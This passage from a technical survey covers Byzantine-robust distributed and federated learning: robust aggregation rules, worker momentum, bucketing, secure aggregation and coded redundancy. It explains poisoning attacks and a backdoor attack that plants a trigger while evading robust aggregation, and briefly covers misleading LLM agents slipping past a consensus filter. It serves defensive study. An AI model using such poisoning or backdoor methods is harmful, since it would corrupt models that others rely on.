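Even with the best possible rule, the squared error in a single round can be of the order of f/n times the squared distance between honest vectors. To reduce the error further, the honest vectors themselves must move closer together. Like the Lausanne group, which had the same idea independently, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send its momentum,

m<sub>i</sub>(t) = (1 − β)·g<sub>i</sub>(t) + β·m<sub>i</sub>(t − 1),

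where g<sub>i</sub>(t) is its latest gradient and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, this is roughly an average over the last 100 gradients.

Such an average cancels most random noise but keeps a steady bias. Suppose momentum moves the honest reports in the original example ten times closer to their average, to 0.978, 1.008, 1.018, 1.038 and 1.058. The faulty workers still send 0.75, which is now about nine standard deviations below that average.

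| Rule | Result without momentum | Result with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 0.75 | 1.04 |

All three robust rules now do better than averaging. The faulty workers can adapt by sending 0.993, which is as close to the new average in relative terms as 0.75 was to the old one. The rules then fail again, but all the errors are a tenth as large as before.

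Computing momentum on the server after aggregation would not help, because each past result already contains the bias. This momentum also does not depend on which worker sent which gradient, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum works with any rule whose squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the squared spread of the honest vectors. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the gradient after T rounds is at most

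√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + f/n) ).

This tends to zero as T grows, so a steady attack no longer leaves a permanent error, but it can still slow training. If ten of 100 workers are faulty, the sum in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds as without faults.

The result requires a smooth loss, a reliable server, and honest workers whose gradients are unbiased, bounded-variance estimates of the same vector. The loss need not be convex, whereas an earlier method by Alistarh and colleagues, which also tracked workers over time, required convexity.

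### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that medians and Krum can fail without any faulty workers. They trained on MNIST images in which half showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Sixteen honest workers each drew one image per round from the same mixture. Gradients from the two most common digits formed the densest group, so the median rules and Krum kept selecting only those. Accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of those two digits in the data.

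To avoid this bias toward the middle, they proposed centered clipping. The server starts from a reference vector v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n)·Σ<sub>i</sub> (m<sub>i</sub> − v) × min(1, τ/‖m<sub>i</sub> − v‖).

The formula caps the length of each worker's difference from v at τ and then averages the differences. No worker can move the result by more than τ/n, but an unusual honest vector still contributes. RSA also limits each worker's pull, but here small differences have only small effects.

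For the seven reports, let v be 1.0 and τ be 0.5. If the two faulty workers send 50, clipping reduces each one's difference from v to 0.5, and the result is 1.16 instead of the plain average of 15.01. If they send 0.75, every report is within 0.5 of v, so clipping changes none of them. The false values are simply averaged with the honest ones, and the result is 0.94.

How well this works in the worst case is less certain. The proof covers at most 10% faulty workers, so it does not cover even one fault among seven. Its constant is 4,000, so with 10% faulty workers it allows an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve these figures.

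Choosing τ is also difficult, because the proof sets it according to the spread of the honest reports, which the server does not know. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a counterexample for a fixed τ. Suppose v and all the honest reports are 0, and the faulty workers report τ/2. Clipping leaves every report unchanged, so the result is fτ/(2n), whereas a majority vote would give 0. With two faults among seven workers and τ = 0.5, the error is 0.07.

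Centered clipping did better in experiments than its proof guarantees. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five were faulty in most tests, and 11 were faulty in the test of reversed gradients. Momentum generally improved every rule, especially against the two 2019 attacks. Centered clipping was the best rule in almost all tests, and its accuracy came close to that of training without an attack. Its accuracy changed little when they varied τ from 0.1 to 1,000.

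### Attacks and defenses in 2025 and 2026

Worker momentum has become a standard part of the defense. According to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), a robust rule alone is not enough, because small changes within the variance of honest workers accumulate, and each worker must also reduce noise. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) adds a second momentum step and tests the resulting method against both 2019 attacks.

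Malinovsky and colleagues combined worker momentum with Muon, a recent optimizer for large models, and tested the combination on image classifiers and a language model with 38 million parameters. Under attack, it did better than the versions they tried that were based on ordinary gradient descent. The guarantee still leaves an error when honest workers hold different data.

The attacks have also improved. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) includes both 2019 attacks in its four tests. For the reversed-gradient attack, it searches in every round for the strength that moves the robust rule's result furthest from the honest average. A defense that withstands the attack at one fixed strength may fail when the strength is chosen this way.

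New defenses that judge workers by distance alone still have the old weakness. In *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026), workers exchange vectors without a server and are more likely to ignore messages that look suspicious. Against one attack, honest workers kept 13% of honest messages and under 3% of false ones. Against the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, they kept 21% of honest messages and 33% of false ones, so the filter dropped honest messages more often than false ones. The basic version of the method failed badly, but a second version, which lets the effect of past errors decay, kept the damage within limits.

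Long-term records of each worker can do better. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) gives every worker a reputation that builds up over rounds. It reports 67.3% accuracy when 20% of workers are faulty and use the same small shifts, compared with 58.4% for Krum. This fits the argument for memory, though Krum without momentum is a weak baseline.

The same problem arises when participants exchange text instead of gradients. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) converts language-model agents' answers into vectors and accepts those within a certain angle of the center. It tested 40 attacks that supported the majority's verdict with misleading evidence, and 90% of the most evasive ones fell inside the accepted region. Narrowing the region would have excluded more of them, but it already barely contained the honest answers.

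### Hidden behavior in a model that converges

An attacker who ruins a model's accuracy is easy to notice, and the operator can respond by excluding groups of workers and watching what changes. Baruch and colleagues therefore consider this threat less interesting than a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor while leaving ordinary accuracy almost intact.

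In their test, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, and the model was supposed to label every image with the square as class 0. Twelve of 51 workers trained toward this goal while keeping their parameters within a small fraction of a standard deviation of the honest average. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 59.6% | – |
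| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |

On MNIST, the trigger worked on at least 99.9% of images under all three robust rules, and normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An operator training a new model would have no earlier result to compare it with, and so little reason to suspect anything. Averaging again diluted the small changes, but in another MNIST test with larger changes, the trigger worked on every image under averaging.

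Convergence theorems do not rule out backdoors. They show that the gradient of the honest workers' loss becomes small. If no honest worker's data contain the trigger, that loss does not depend on how the model responds to it, so a model with the backdoor can satisfy the theorem as well as one without it. A network with a million parameters has many solutions that fit the honest data about equally well, and the attacker only has to influence which one training reaches. Momentum reduces how much the attacker can influence this, but its convergence proof does not cover the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors an open challenge, separate from the attacks they study.

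Limiting each worker's influence doesn't reliably stop attacks either. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested a backdoor attacker that adapts to the defense. When the defense limits the length of each update, the attacker sends updates of exactly the permitted length. A limit low enough to stop this attack would greatly reduce the model's accuracy. The median of means provably limits the effect of any single update, but the attacker still pushed the result in the desired direction.

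Robust rules block some backdoors. *LiBRA* (2026) compares Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan with versions that select workers by fingerprints of their models' output scores. Krum and Multi-Krum kept the attack's success rate below 40% in all eleven settings. Bulyan did so in ten. In the other, which used a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time against Bulyan and 10.2% against its fingerprint version. All three runs in that setting used the same random seed, so the size of the difference between the two versions is uncertain. Under the single-pixel attack, Bulyan included a faulty worker in only 24 of 90 rounds.

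## Federated learning: honest workers with different data

Federated learning lets many participants train one model while each keeps its own data. Phones can improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way, and hospitals can build a diagnostic model without sharing their records. Yang and colleagues justify such systems by the need for privacy and by limits on communication, such as those in sensor networks. The training loop still has a server and n workers, which this literature often calls clients.

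The guarantees for Krum, the trimmed mean and worker momentum assume that all honest workers sample from the same distribution, so their gradients differ only by noise. This is rarely true in federated learning. A children's hospital and a hospital for adults would report different gradients even if each used every record it had. Larger mini-batches and momentum reduce noise but not this difference, which is called heterogeneity.

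### Rare data and false data

Suppose seven hospitals train a model with one parameter, and each computes its gradient from all its records. Five treat adults and report 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The other two treat children and each report 5. All seven are honest, and the average of their gradients is 2.16. But a server that allows for two faulty workers gets 1.2, whether it uses the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. It would still get 1.2 if the two children's hospitals reported 50, so the update does not reflect how badly the model fits children.

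*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a more extreme example. If 11 workers hold −1 and ten hold 1, the average is about −0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1, the value with a majority of one.

They also trained a classifier on MNIST digits with 20 workers, none of them faulty. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different workers held different digits. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the entry-by-entry median reached only 80.4%, because the model learned little beyond the most common digits. When every worker sampled from the same mixture, the median reached 97.7%.

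An attacker can produce a similar imbalance even when the data are balanced. In the mimic attack, every faulty worker copies the same honest worker, as in one of the RSA tests, so that worker's data count several times. Karimireddy and colleagues add a way to choose which worker to copy. The attackers watch the honest workers for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which the honest workers' vectors vary most, and copy a worker far out in that direction. With five faulty workers out of 25, this attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 37%, while plain averaging still reached 93%.

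### An error that more training cannot remove

The possible harm depends on how much the honest workers differ. Researchers usually assume that there is a constant G such that, for all parameters x,

(1/|N|)·Σ<sub>i∈N</sub> ‖g<sub>i</sub>(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ G².

Here N is the set of honest workers, g<sub>i</sub>(x) is the gradient of worker i's loss on its own data, and g(x) is the average of the honest workers' gradients. For the seven hospitals, the left side is 3.29, so G must be at least 1.81.

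Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)·G². Their proof again uses two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose up to ten of 100 workers are faulty and G is 1. Ninety workers always report a gradient of x, and the other ten always report x − 3.16.

In the first situation, all 100 workers are honest. The average gradient is x − 0.316, so the best value of x is 0.316. In the second, the ten workers are faulty and have invented their data, so the best value is 0. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it must choose the same x. The best compromise is 0.158, where the honest gradient has a length of 0.158 in either case. The squared length is 0.025, or (f/n)·G²/4 in general for this construction.

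This limit, unlike the one for rules without memory, also applies to a server that tracks each worker over time, because the ten workers behave identically in both situations in every round. More data or more rounds do not help. Su and Vaidya's four-agent example relied on the same ambiguity, and the new result shows how large the resulting error must be.

The limit no longer applies if the honest workers' gradients become equal as training progresses. Karimireddy and colleagues replace G² with B² times the squared length of the average honest gradient. When that average is zero, every honest gradient must also be zero, so one set of parameters suits all honest workers, much as under 2f-redundancy. A model with enough parameters to fit everyone's training data can meet this condition, and in their tests B² fell as the models grew. But their proof holds only for small B², which must be below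 1/6 with ten faulty workers out of 100 and a robust rule whose error constant is 1.

A constant G is also unrealistic for some very simple models. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line. One worker's gradient is x and another's is always 0, so the average squared difference from their mean is x²/4, which grows without limit as x increases. The paper therefore combines the two conditions and allows the average squared difference to be as large as G² + B²‖g(x)‖².

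Under this condition, no algorithm can give any guarantee unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

If B is 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. If B² is 1, the faulty share must be below a third, and if B² is 8, below a tenth. For strongly convex losses with curvature μ, the remaining error in the loss is at least

(1/(8μ)) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G².

When ten of 100 workers are faulty, raising B² from 0 to 7 increases the middle factor from 0.125 to 1. Differences between honest workers therefore reduce both a system's accuracy and the number of faults it can tolerate.

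### Bucketing

Bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, makes the vectors more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In each round, the server randomly divides the n vectors into buckets of at most s, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages. Byzantine gradient descent also averages within batches, but its batches are fixed.

With seven hospitals and s = 2, one possible draw gives the buckets (0.6, 5), (0.9, 1.2), (1.0, 5) and 1.4 alone. Their averages are 2.8, 1.05, 3.0 and 1.4, and the median of these is 2.1, close to the honest average of 2.16. In one draw out of seven, both children's hospitals are in the same bucket and the median stays well below 2. In the other draws, it is between 1.9 and 2.2.

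As in Byzantine gradient descent, one faulty vector corrupts its bucket's average. If the last two reports were false and equal to 50, the first draw would give a median of 13.35. Averaging in buckets of s divides the variance between honest vectors by s, but it can also multiply the share of vectors that are faulty by s. Two faults among seven workers are too many for buckets of two. With 100 workers, ten faults and buckets of four, at most ten of the 25 averages are corrupted, which a median can withstand.

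When the bucket size s is matched to the fraction of faulty workers, bucketing reduces the squared error of Krum or the geometric median to the order of f/n times the squared distance between honest vectors. For the entry-by-entry median, this bound is larger by a factor of d, the number of entries in each vector. A rule that achieves the f/n error, combined with worker momentum, reaches the (f/n)·G² limit up to constant factors.

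The guarantee for Krum holds only when up to a quarter of the workers are faulty. Karimireddy and colleagues write that the original analysis overlooked the fact that Krum chooses a vector after seeing the noisy vectors. The chosen vector's expected error can therefore be much larger than that of a vector from an honest worker chosen in advance. Their proof avoids this problem but covers fewer faulty workers.

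The table shows accuracy on MNIST when workers hold different digits. The first two result columns are from the test with rare digits and no faulty workers, and the last two are from the mimic attack. Each bucket holds two vectors.

| Rule | No faults | No faults, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
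| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped every rule that favors a typical vector. Centered clipping, which does not discard unusual vectors, worked almost as well without bucketing. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping in practice.

### Nearest-neighbor mixing

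Bucketing depends on a favorable random draw in each round. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fixing by Mixing* that this weakens its worst-case protection. Their alternative, nearest-neighbor mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

If the seven reports include two 50s, each of the five honest reports becomes 1.02, the average of all five. Each 50 becomes 20.72, the average of 50, 50, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return the honest average of 1.02.

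Mixing does not help the children's hospitals. Their reports of 5 become 2.72, the other five reports become 1.02, and all three rules again return 1.02. This is further from the honest average of 2.16 than the 1.2 they returned without mixing. The method protects against the worst case, in which the two unusual reports are false, but if those reports are true, it makes the result less representative of the children's hospitals.

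Allouah and colleagues measure a rule by a number κ. For any n − f of the vectors, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most κ times the average squared distance of those vectors from that average. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). After T rounds of gradient descent with full local gradients, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. A κ of order f/n therefore gives the best possible result, up to a constant factor.

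Mixing reduces κ to at most

(8f/(n − f)) × (κ + 1).

With one faulty worker out of 100, this reduces a κ of 6 to 0.57. With ten, the formula gives 6.2, so the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement, although the method may still help in practice.

The main test used MNIST with very uneven data and 17 workers, four of them faulty. It included five attacks, among them mimicry, small shifts and reversed gradients. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most.

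| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing was the most reliable method, but not always the most accurate. With the geometric median, bucketing reached 91.3% against one attack that reversed gradients, compared with 86.3% for mixing. The results somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because they record the highest accuracy at any point in training. Even by this measure, the best worst-case accuracy was 19 percentage points below the 98% that averaging reached without faults.

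### Averaging agreement

These methods rely on a trusted server. Without one, each participant must combine the vectors it receives, and a faulty participant can send different vectors to different recipients. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved that learning in this setting is equivalent to a new agreement problem, so a solution to either gives a solution to the other.

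They call it averaging agreement. Each honest participant starts with a vector, and Δ is the largest distance between any two of these vectors. In its deterministic form, a protocol solves the problem with constant C if, for any whole number N that the participants choose,

- the largest distance between two honest outputs is at most Δ/2<sup>N</sup>, and
- the average of the honest outputs is within C·Δ of the average of the honest inputs.

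The first condition is like that of approximate agreement. The second replaces validity with closeness to the honest average, which suits training better.

To turn such a protocol into a learning method, the participants start from the same model and repeat three steps:

1. Each computes a gradient at its own copy of the model.
2. They run averaging agreement on the gradients, with greater precision in later rounds, and each updates its copy with the result.
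3. They run averaging agreement on the copies themselves, which halves the largest distance between them.

The honest copies end up as close together as the participants require. The gradient of the average honest loss ends up no longer than about C·K, where K is the largest difference between two honest participants' gradients at the same parameters.

For the reverse direction, each participant i holds a vector v<sub>i</sub> and sets its loss to the squared distance between the model and v<sub>i</sub>. The model that minimizes the average loss is then the average of the vectors, so any learning method that gets close to this minimum also solves averaging agreement.

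Because of this equivalence, limits on agreement are also limits on learning. When messages can take any length of time, neither is possible with n ≤ 3f, and C cannot be below 2f/(n − f). With ten participants, one of them faulty, the result may differ from the average of the honest vectors by 22% of the largest distance between them.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two protocols. The first repeatedly averages the tightest group of vectors. When few participants are faulty, its C is within a factor of about 1.5 of the best possible, but it requires n ≥ 6f + 1, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of participants. The second combines a broadcast that prevents equivocation with an entry-by-entry trimmed mean. It requires only n ≥ 3f + 1, but its C is 4f/√(n − f). With 100 participants and ten faults, this C is 4.2, while the lower limit is 0.22.

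Exact consensus is unnecessary. Neither requirement on n depends on the number of parameters, unlike the limits for the convex-hull condition. With one fault, the second protocol needs only four participants for a model of any size.

In tests with ten machines, the first protocol slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 when the machines' data had the same distribution, and by almost triple that factor when the data differed. The second was more than ten times slower than plain averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that their methods, like others in the field, filter out outliers and may discard minorities with very different views.

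### How close to the honest average?

The constant C compares the error with the largest distance between honest vectors, which may be much larger than the error that faulty participants can force. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) uses a stricter measure. The average of any n − f vectors could be the true honest average, or centroid, so the best choice is the center of the smallest ball that contains all these possible averages. Even this choice may be off by the ball's radius, so the paper compares an algorithm's error with that radius.

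For the hospitals, the averages of five reports range from 1.02 to 2.72. The best choice is the midpoint, 1.87, which is at most 0.85 from the truth. A rule that returns 1.2 may be off by 1.52, or 1.8 times as much. Cambus and Melnyk call this ratio the approximation ratio and show how it depends on the validity condition. The table gives their results for systems where messages arrive on time.

| Validity condition | Ratio | With a million parameters |
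|---|---|---|
| Output in the convex hull of the honest vectors | at least 2d | at least 2,000,000 |
| Output in the box around the honest vectors | at most 2√d | at most 2,000 |
| If all honest vectors are equal, output that vector | 3.8 (tightest group) | 3.8 |
| The same, but only if nobody is faulty | 1 | 1 |

The convex-hull condition, the safest of the four, allows the worst approximation of the average. The last two rows have lower ratios, but their algorithms require exponential computation, and the algorithm in the last row also needs more participants than the model has parameters. Cambus and Melnyk therefore favor the box, which needs only n > 3f and polynomial computation. Trimming each entry has the same bound of 2√d. A better ratio still does not guarantee that every update reduces the loss, as the earlier example of a harmful update inside the box shows.

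### Poisoned data and arbitrary gradients

In data poisoning, a client follows the protocol but does harm by training on false data. A Byzantine worker can do this too, or it can send any other vector. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, summarizes an argument that the Byzantine threat is less serious than it looks, because although arbitrary vectors may do more damage, poisoned data are easier to introduce and harder to detect. If poisoning is the realistic threat, Byzantine defenses may be stronger than necessary.

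Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, found a setting where the two attacks do equal harm. Each user has a personal model, and a penalty ties it to a shared one, as in elastic averaging and RSA. If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge, the attacker can also do so with false data. The attacker works out which personal model would produce the gradient they converge to, then labels random inputs according to that model. With enough of these examples, honest training on them brings the shared model as close to the target as the attacker likes.

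The proof assumes convex losses and a system that learns any user's preferred model if that user supplies enough data. It compares only the points where training converges, so it does not cover a gradient attack that never converges. Replacing the squared-distance penalty with an unsquared one limited the attack in the paper's experiments, for much the same reason that RSA limits each worker's influence.

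A later result does not need personal models. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that poisoned data alone can force an error of the order of (f/n)·G²/μ in the training loss. A trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves the same order against arbitrary gradients. The example with ten unusual workers shows why poisoned data is enough to force this error, because the faulty workers there behave exactly like honest workers with false data. No defense designed only for poisoning could guarantee a smaller order of error, so a defense against Byzantine workers is not excessive by this measure.

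They also compared a few fully poisoned datasets with a little poison in every dataset. If b of each worker's m examples may be false as well, the error is of the order of

(f/n)·G²/μ + (b/m)·σ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient within one worker's data. Corrupting all the records of ten hospitals out of 100 is thus worse than corrupting a tenth of every hospital's records if the hospitals differ more from each other than their own records do.

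These results concern the loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) examined performance on new data and found a difference. They used uniform stability, a property that limits how much replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any example. A stable method cannot depend too heavily on individual examples, so it should do about as well on new data as on the training data.

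The proof concerns a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest spread. Suppose there are 15 workers, five of them faulty. Five honest workers report 1 and five report −1, so the honest average is 0. If the faulty workers all send 2, the ten gradients with the smallest spread are the five 1s and the five 2s, and the rule returns 1.5. The faulty workers also see the honest messages, so if one training example changes, they detect the slightly different gradient and send an enormous number instead. The rule then rejects them and returns roughly 0, so changing one example moves the result by about 1.5.

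Workers with poisoned data cannot do this, because they commit to a dataset before training starts and their gradients obey the same limits as honest ones. For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues proved that poisoning adds instability of the order of f/(n − f). Byzantine workers can add at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) if they make up a third or more of the total. Leaving out constants, the resulting errors on new data differ by a factor of

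(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)),

which is 2 for five faulty workers out of 15 and 3 for seven.

In a simulation of this setup with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst poisoning attack for every f from 1 to 7. The proven difference begins only when a third of the workers are faulty. Below that share, nobody has yet proved whether the gap is more than a constant factor. The proof uses an artificial problem and one aggregation rule, so the size of the gap in an ordinary training run is unknown. The two threats can still have different effects on new data even when their effects on training loss are equal.

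### How many clients can an attacker control?

A third of all clients is a large share to corrupt. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production federated learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues challenged the large corrupted shares that researchers assume. A NeurIPS reviewer had raised a similar objection to Krum's tests. The mimic test above had 20% faulty workers and the main mixing test 24%. In a service with a million phones, 20% would be 200,000, and an attacker would have to control the training software on each of them to send arbitrary gradients.

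The theory partly supports this objection. The unavoidable error is proportional to f/n, so with 1,000 corrupted phones in a million, it is 200 times smaller than with 200,000. But a small share of corrupted phones does not make plain averaging safe. If the server picks 100 phones at random for each round and one phone in 1,000 is corrupted, about 95 of every 1,000 rounds will include at least one corrupted phone, and a single enormous vector can ruin the model. The server still needs some protection, though it may be able to use a milder rule that keeps more of the honest minority's data.

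Farhadkhani and colleagues replied in their 2022 paper that an attacker may not need to break into any device. Their equivalence result means that false data can do the same harm as false gradients, and fake accounts can easily supply such data. They cite Facebook's report that it removed around six billion fake accounts in 2019. The argument is good when applied to social networks and recommendation systems, where anyone can open an account. It is weaker for a service that can verify its phones, and the number of removed accounts does not show how many would have taken part in training.

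In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised hospital is already 10% of the clients, and one careless data-entry system could have the same effect as an attack. A realistic f depends on who can join and how many participants share the same weakness, so no single percentage suits both phones and hospitals.

### Secure aggregation

A gradient can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so keeping records at a hospital is not enough to keep them private. Secure aggregation addresses this by using cryptography to reveal only the sum of the clients' updates to the server.

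A simple version uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 5. Each pair shares a secret number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. The number is 37 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 80 for B and C.

| Hospital | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 37 + 12 | 50.0 |
| B | 1.2 − 37 + 80 | 44.2 |
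| C | 5 − 12 − 80 | −87.0 |

The messages add up to 7.2, the sum of the true updates, so the server gets the correct average of 2.4. If the secrets are suitably random, the server learns nothing else about any one hospital.

Secure aggregation conflicts with robust aggregation because it is meant to hide the individual vectors that Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbor mixing all compare. A server that receives only the sum can compute only the plain average, which one Byzantine client can control. If hospital C added 300 to its message, the average would rise by 100 and the server could not identify which hospital was responsible.

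Bucketing offers a partial compromise, because the robust rule needs only the average of each bucket. The clients could run secure aggregation within each bucket, so that the server sees 25 averages of four updates each instead of 100 separate updates. But each update is then mixed with only three others. If the buckets change every round while the clients' updates change slowly, the server might recover individual updates by comparing the averages. Larger buckets give more privacy but let each faulty client corrupt a larger share of the averages.

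Boudou and colleagues recommend another cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A client could commit to a dataset before training and then prove in every round that its examples lie in an allowed range and that it computed its update from them. This would prevent clients from sending arbitrary gradients, and so would also prevent the attack that reacts to honest messages. A client could still commit to false data, so Boudou and colleagues say the server must also use a robust learning method.

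## Repeated computation and silent hardware errors

Federated clients cannot repeat each other's work, because each keeps its own data. In a data center, the operator owns all the data and can send the same batch to several workers. Honest workers return the same gradient, so the server can find faults by comparing the gradients, as SIFT did with the results from its three copies of each task. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected repeated computation as too wasteful, but a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how little repetition would be enough.

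### Exact recovery with DRACO

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has several workers compute each gradient, so that the server can recover exactly the sum that a fault-free run would produce. Suppose three workers, at most one of them faulty, process three batches of data whose gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. In ordinary training, each worker takes one batch. If the worker with the first batch is faulty and sends 50, the server receives 50, 1.0 and 1.4. A server that takes the median gets 1.4, but the correct average is 1.0.

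With DRACO, every worker computes all three gradients and sends their sum. The two honest workers send 3.0 and the faulty one sends 50. The server takes the value that two workers sent and divides it by three, which gives exactly 1.0. It would reject a false report of 2.9 just as it rejects 50, so the small shifts described by Baruch and colleagues have no effect here. But the three workers together now process no more data per round than a single worker would.

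Tolerating f faults requires at least 2f + 1 copies of every gradient, however the workers encode their messages. Suppose only 2f workers compute a gradient, and half report one value and half report another. Either half could be faulty, so the server cannot tell which value is correct.

DRACO has two schemes that reach this limit. The repetition code divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, gives each group its own part of the data, and takes a majority vote within each group. The cyclic code arranges n batches in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 neighboring ones. Each worker sends a single weighted sum of its gradients, with weights chosen so that honest messages satisfy 2f fixed equations. As in error-correcting codes, false messages violate the equations in a pattern that the server uses to identify their senders. The server then calculates the total from the remaining messages.

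Every update DRACO makes is the same as in a run without faults, so any convergence proof for ordinary training still holds. Unlike Krum, DRACO doesn't need a limit on the noise in honest gradients. It also doesn't need the loss to be convex. The table shows DRACO's time per step, in seconds, for the image classifier ResNet-152 with 45 workers, five of them faulty.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
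|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO was more than three times as fast as the geometric median, which took the server minutes to calculate. But its workers took about 13 times as long to compute gradients as they did under plain averaging. The slow network made much of this increase less noticeable in the total training time, since communication took up most of that time even under plain averaging. In a cluster that spends most of its time computing gradients, tolerating five faults would make training take roughly eleven times as long.

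The number of copies of each gradient depends on the number of faults, f, and not on the number of workers, n. With 1,000 workers, protecting against one fault takes three copies, and protecting against 100 faults takes 201.

### Fewer copies: DETOX and ByzShield

In *DETOX*, Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) gave up exact recovery to reduce computation. The server randomly sorts the workers into groups of r. All workers in a group compute the same gradient, and the server takes a majority vote within each group. It then applies a robust rule, such as the median or Multi-Krum, to the results.

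With 45 workers, five faults and groups of three, a vote can fail only if a group contains at least two faulty workers. On average, this happens in 0.43 of the 15 groups. The faulty share therefore falls from 11% of the workers to about 3% of the votes, while each worker does three times the usual computation instead of eleven times. Rajput and colleagues tested this arrangement against the small-shift attack on two image-classification tasks:

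| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

DETOX also made each step up to three times as fast, despite the repeated work, because the robust rule had fewer vectors to process. The theory assumes stricter conditions than the tests used. Its guarantee that only a few false votes remain requires that at most one worker in 80 be faulty and that groups be larger, with nine workers each when there are five faults.

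The benefit also depends on faulty workers landing in groups at random. An attacker who knows the groups and can choose which machines to corrupt will corrupt two in the same group. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assigns data to workers in a way that limits this attack. With 15 workers, the server divides each batch into 25 parts. Each worker processes five parts and each part goes to three workers, so the total work is the same as with groups of three. But any two workers share at most one part, so two faulty workers can outvote the honest copy of only that part. If they were in the same group of three, they would control the group's whole share, a fifth of the batch.

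The next table gives the largest share of gradients that the attacker can corrupt by choosing the best set of workers.

| Faulty workers out of 15 | No repetition | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
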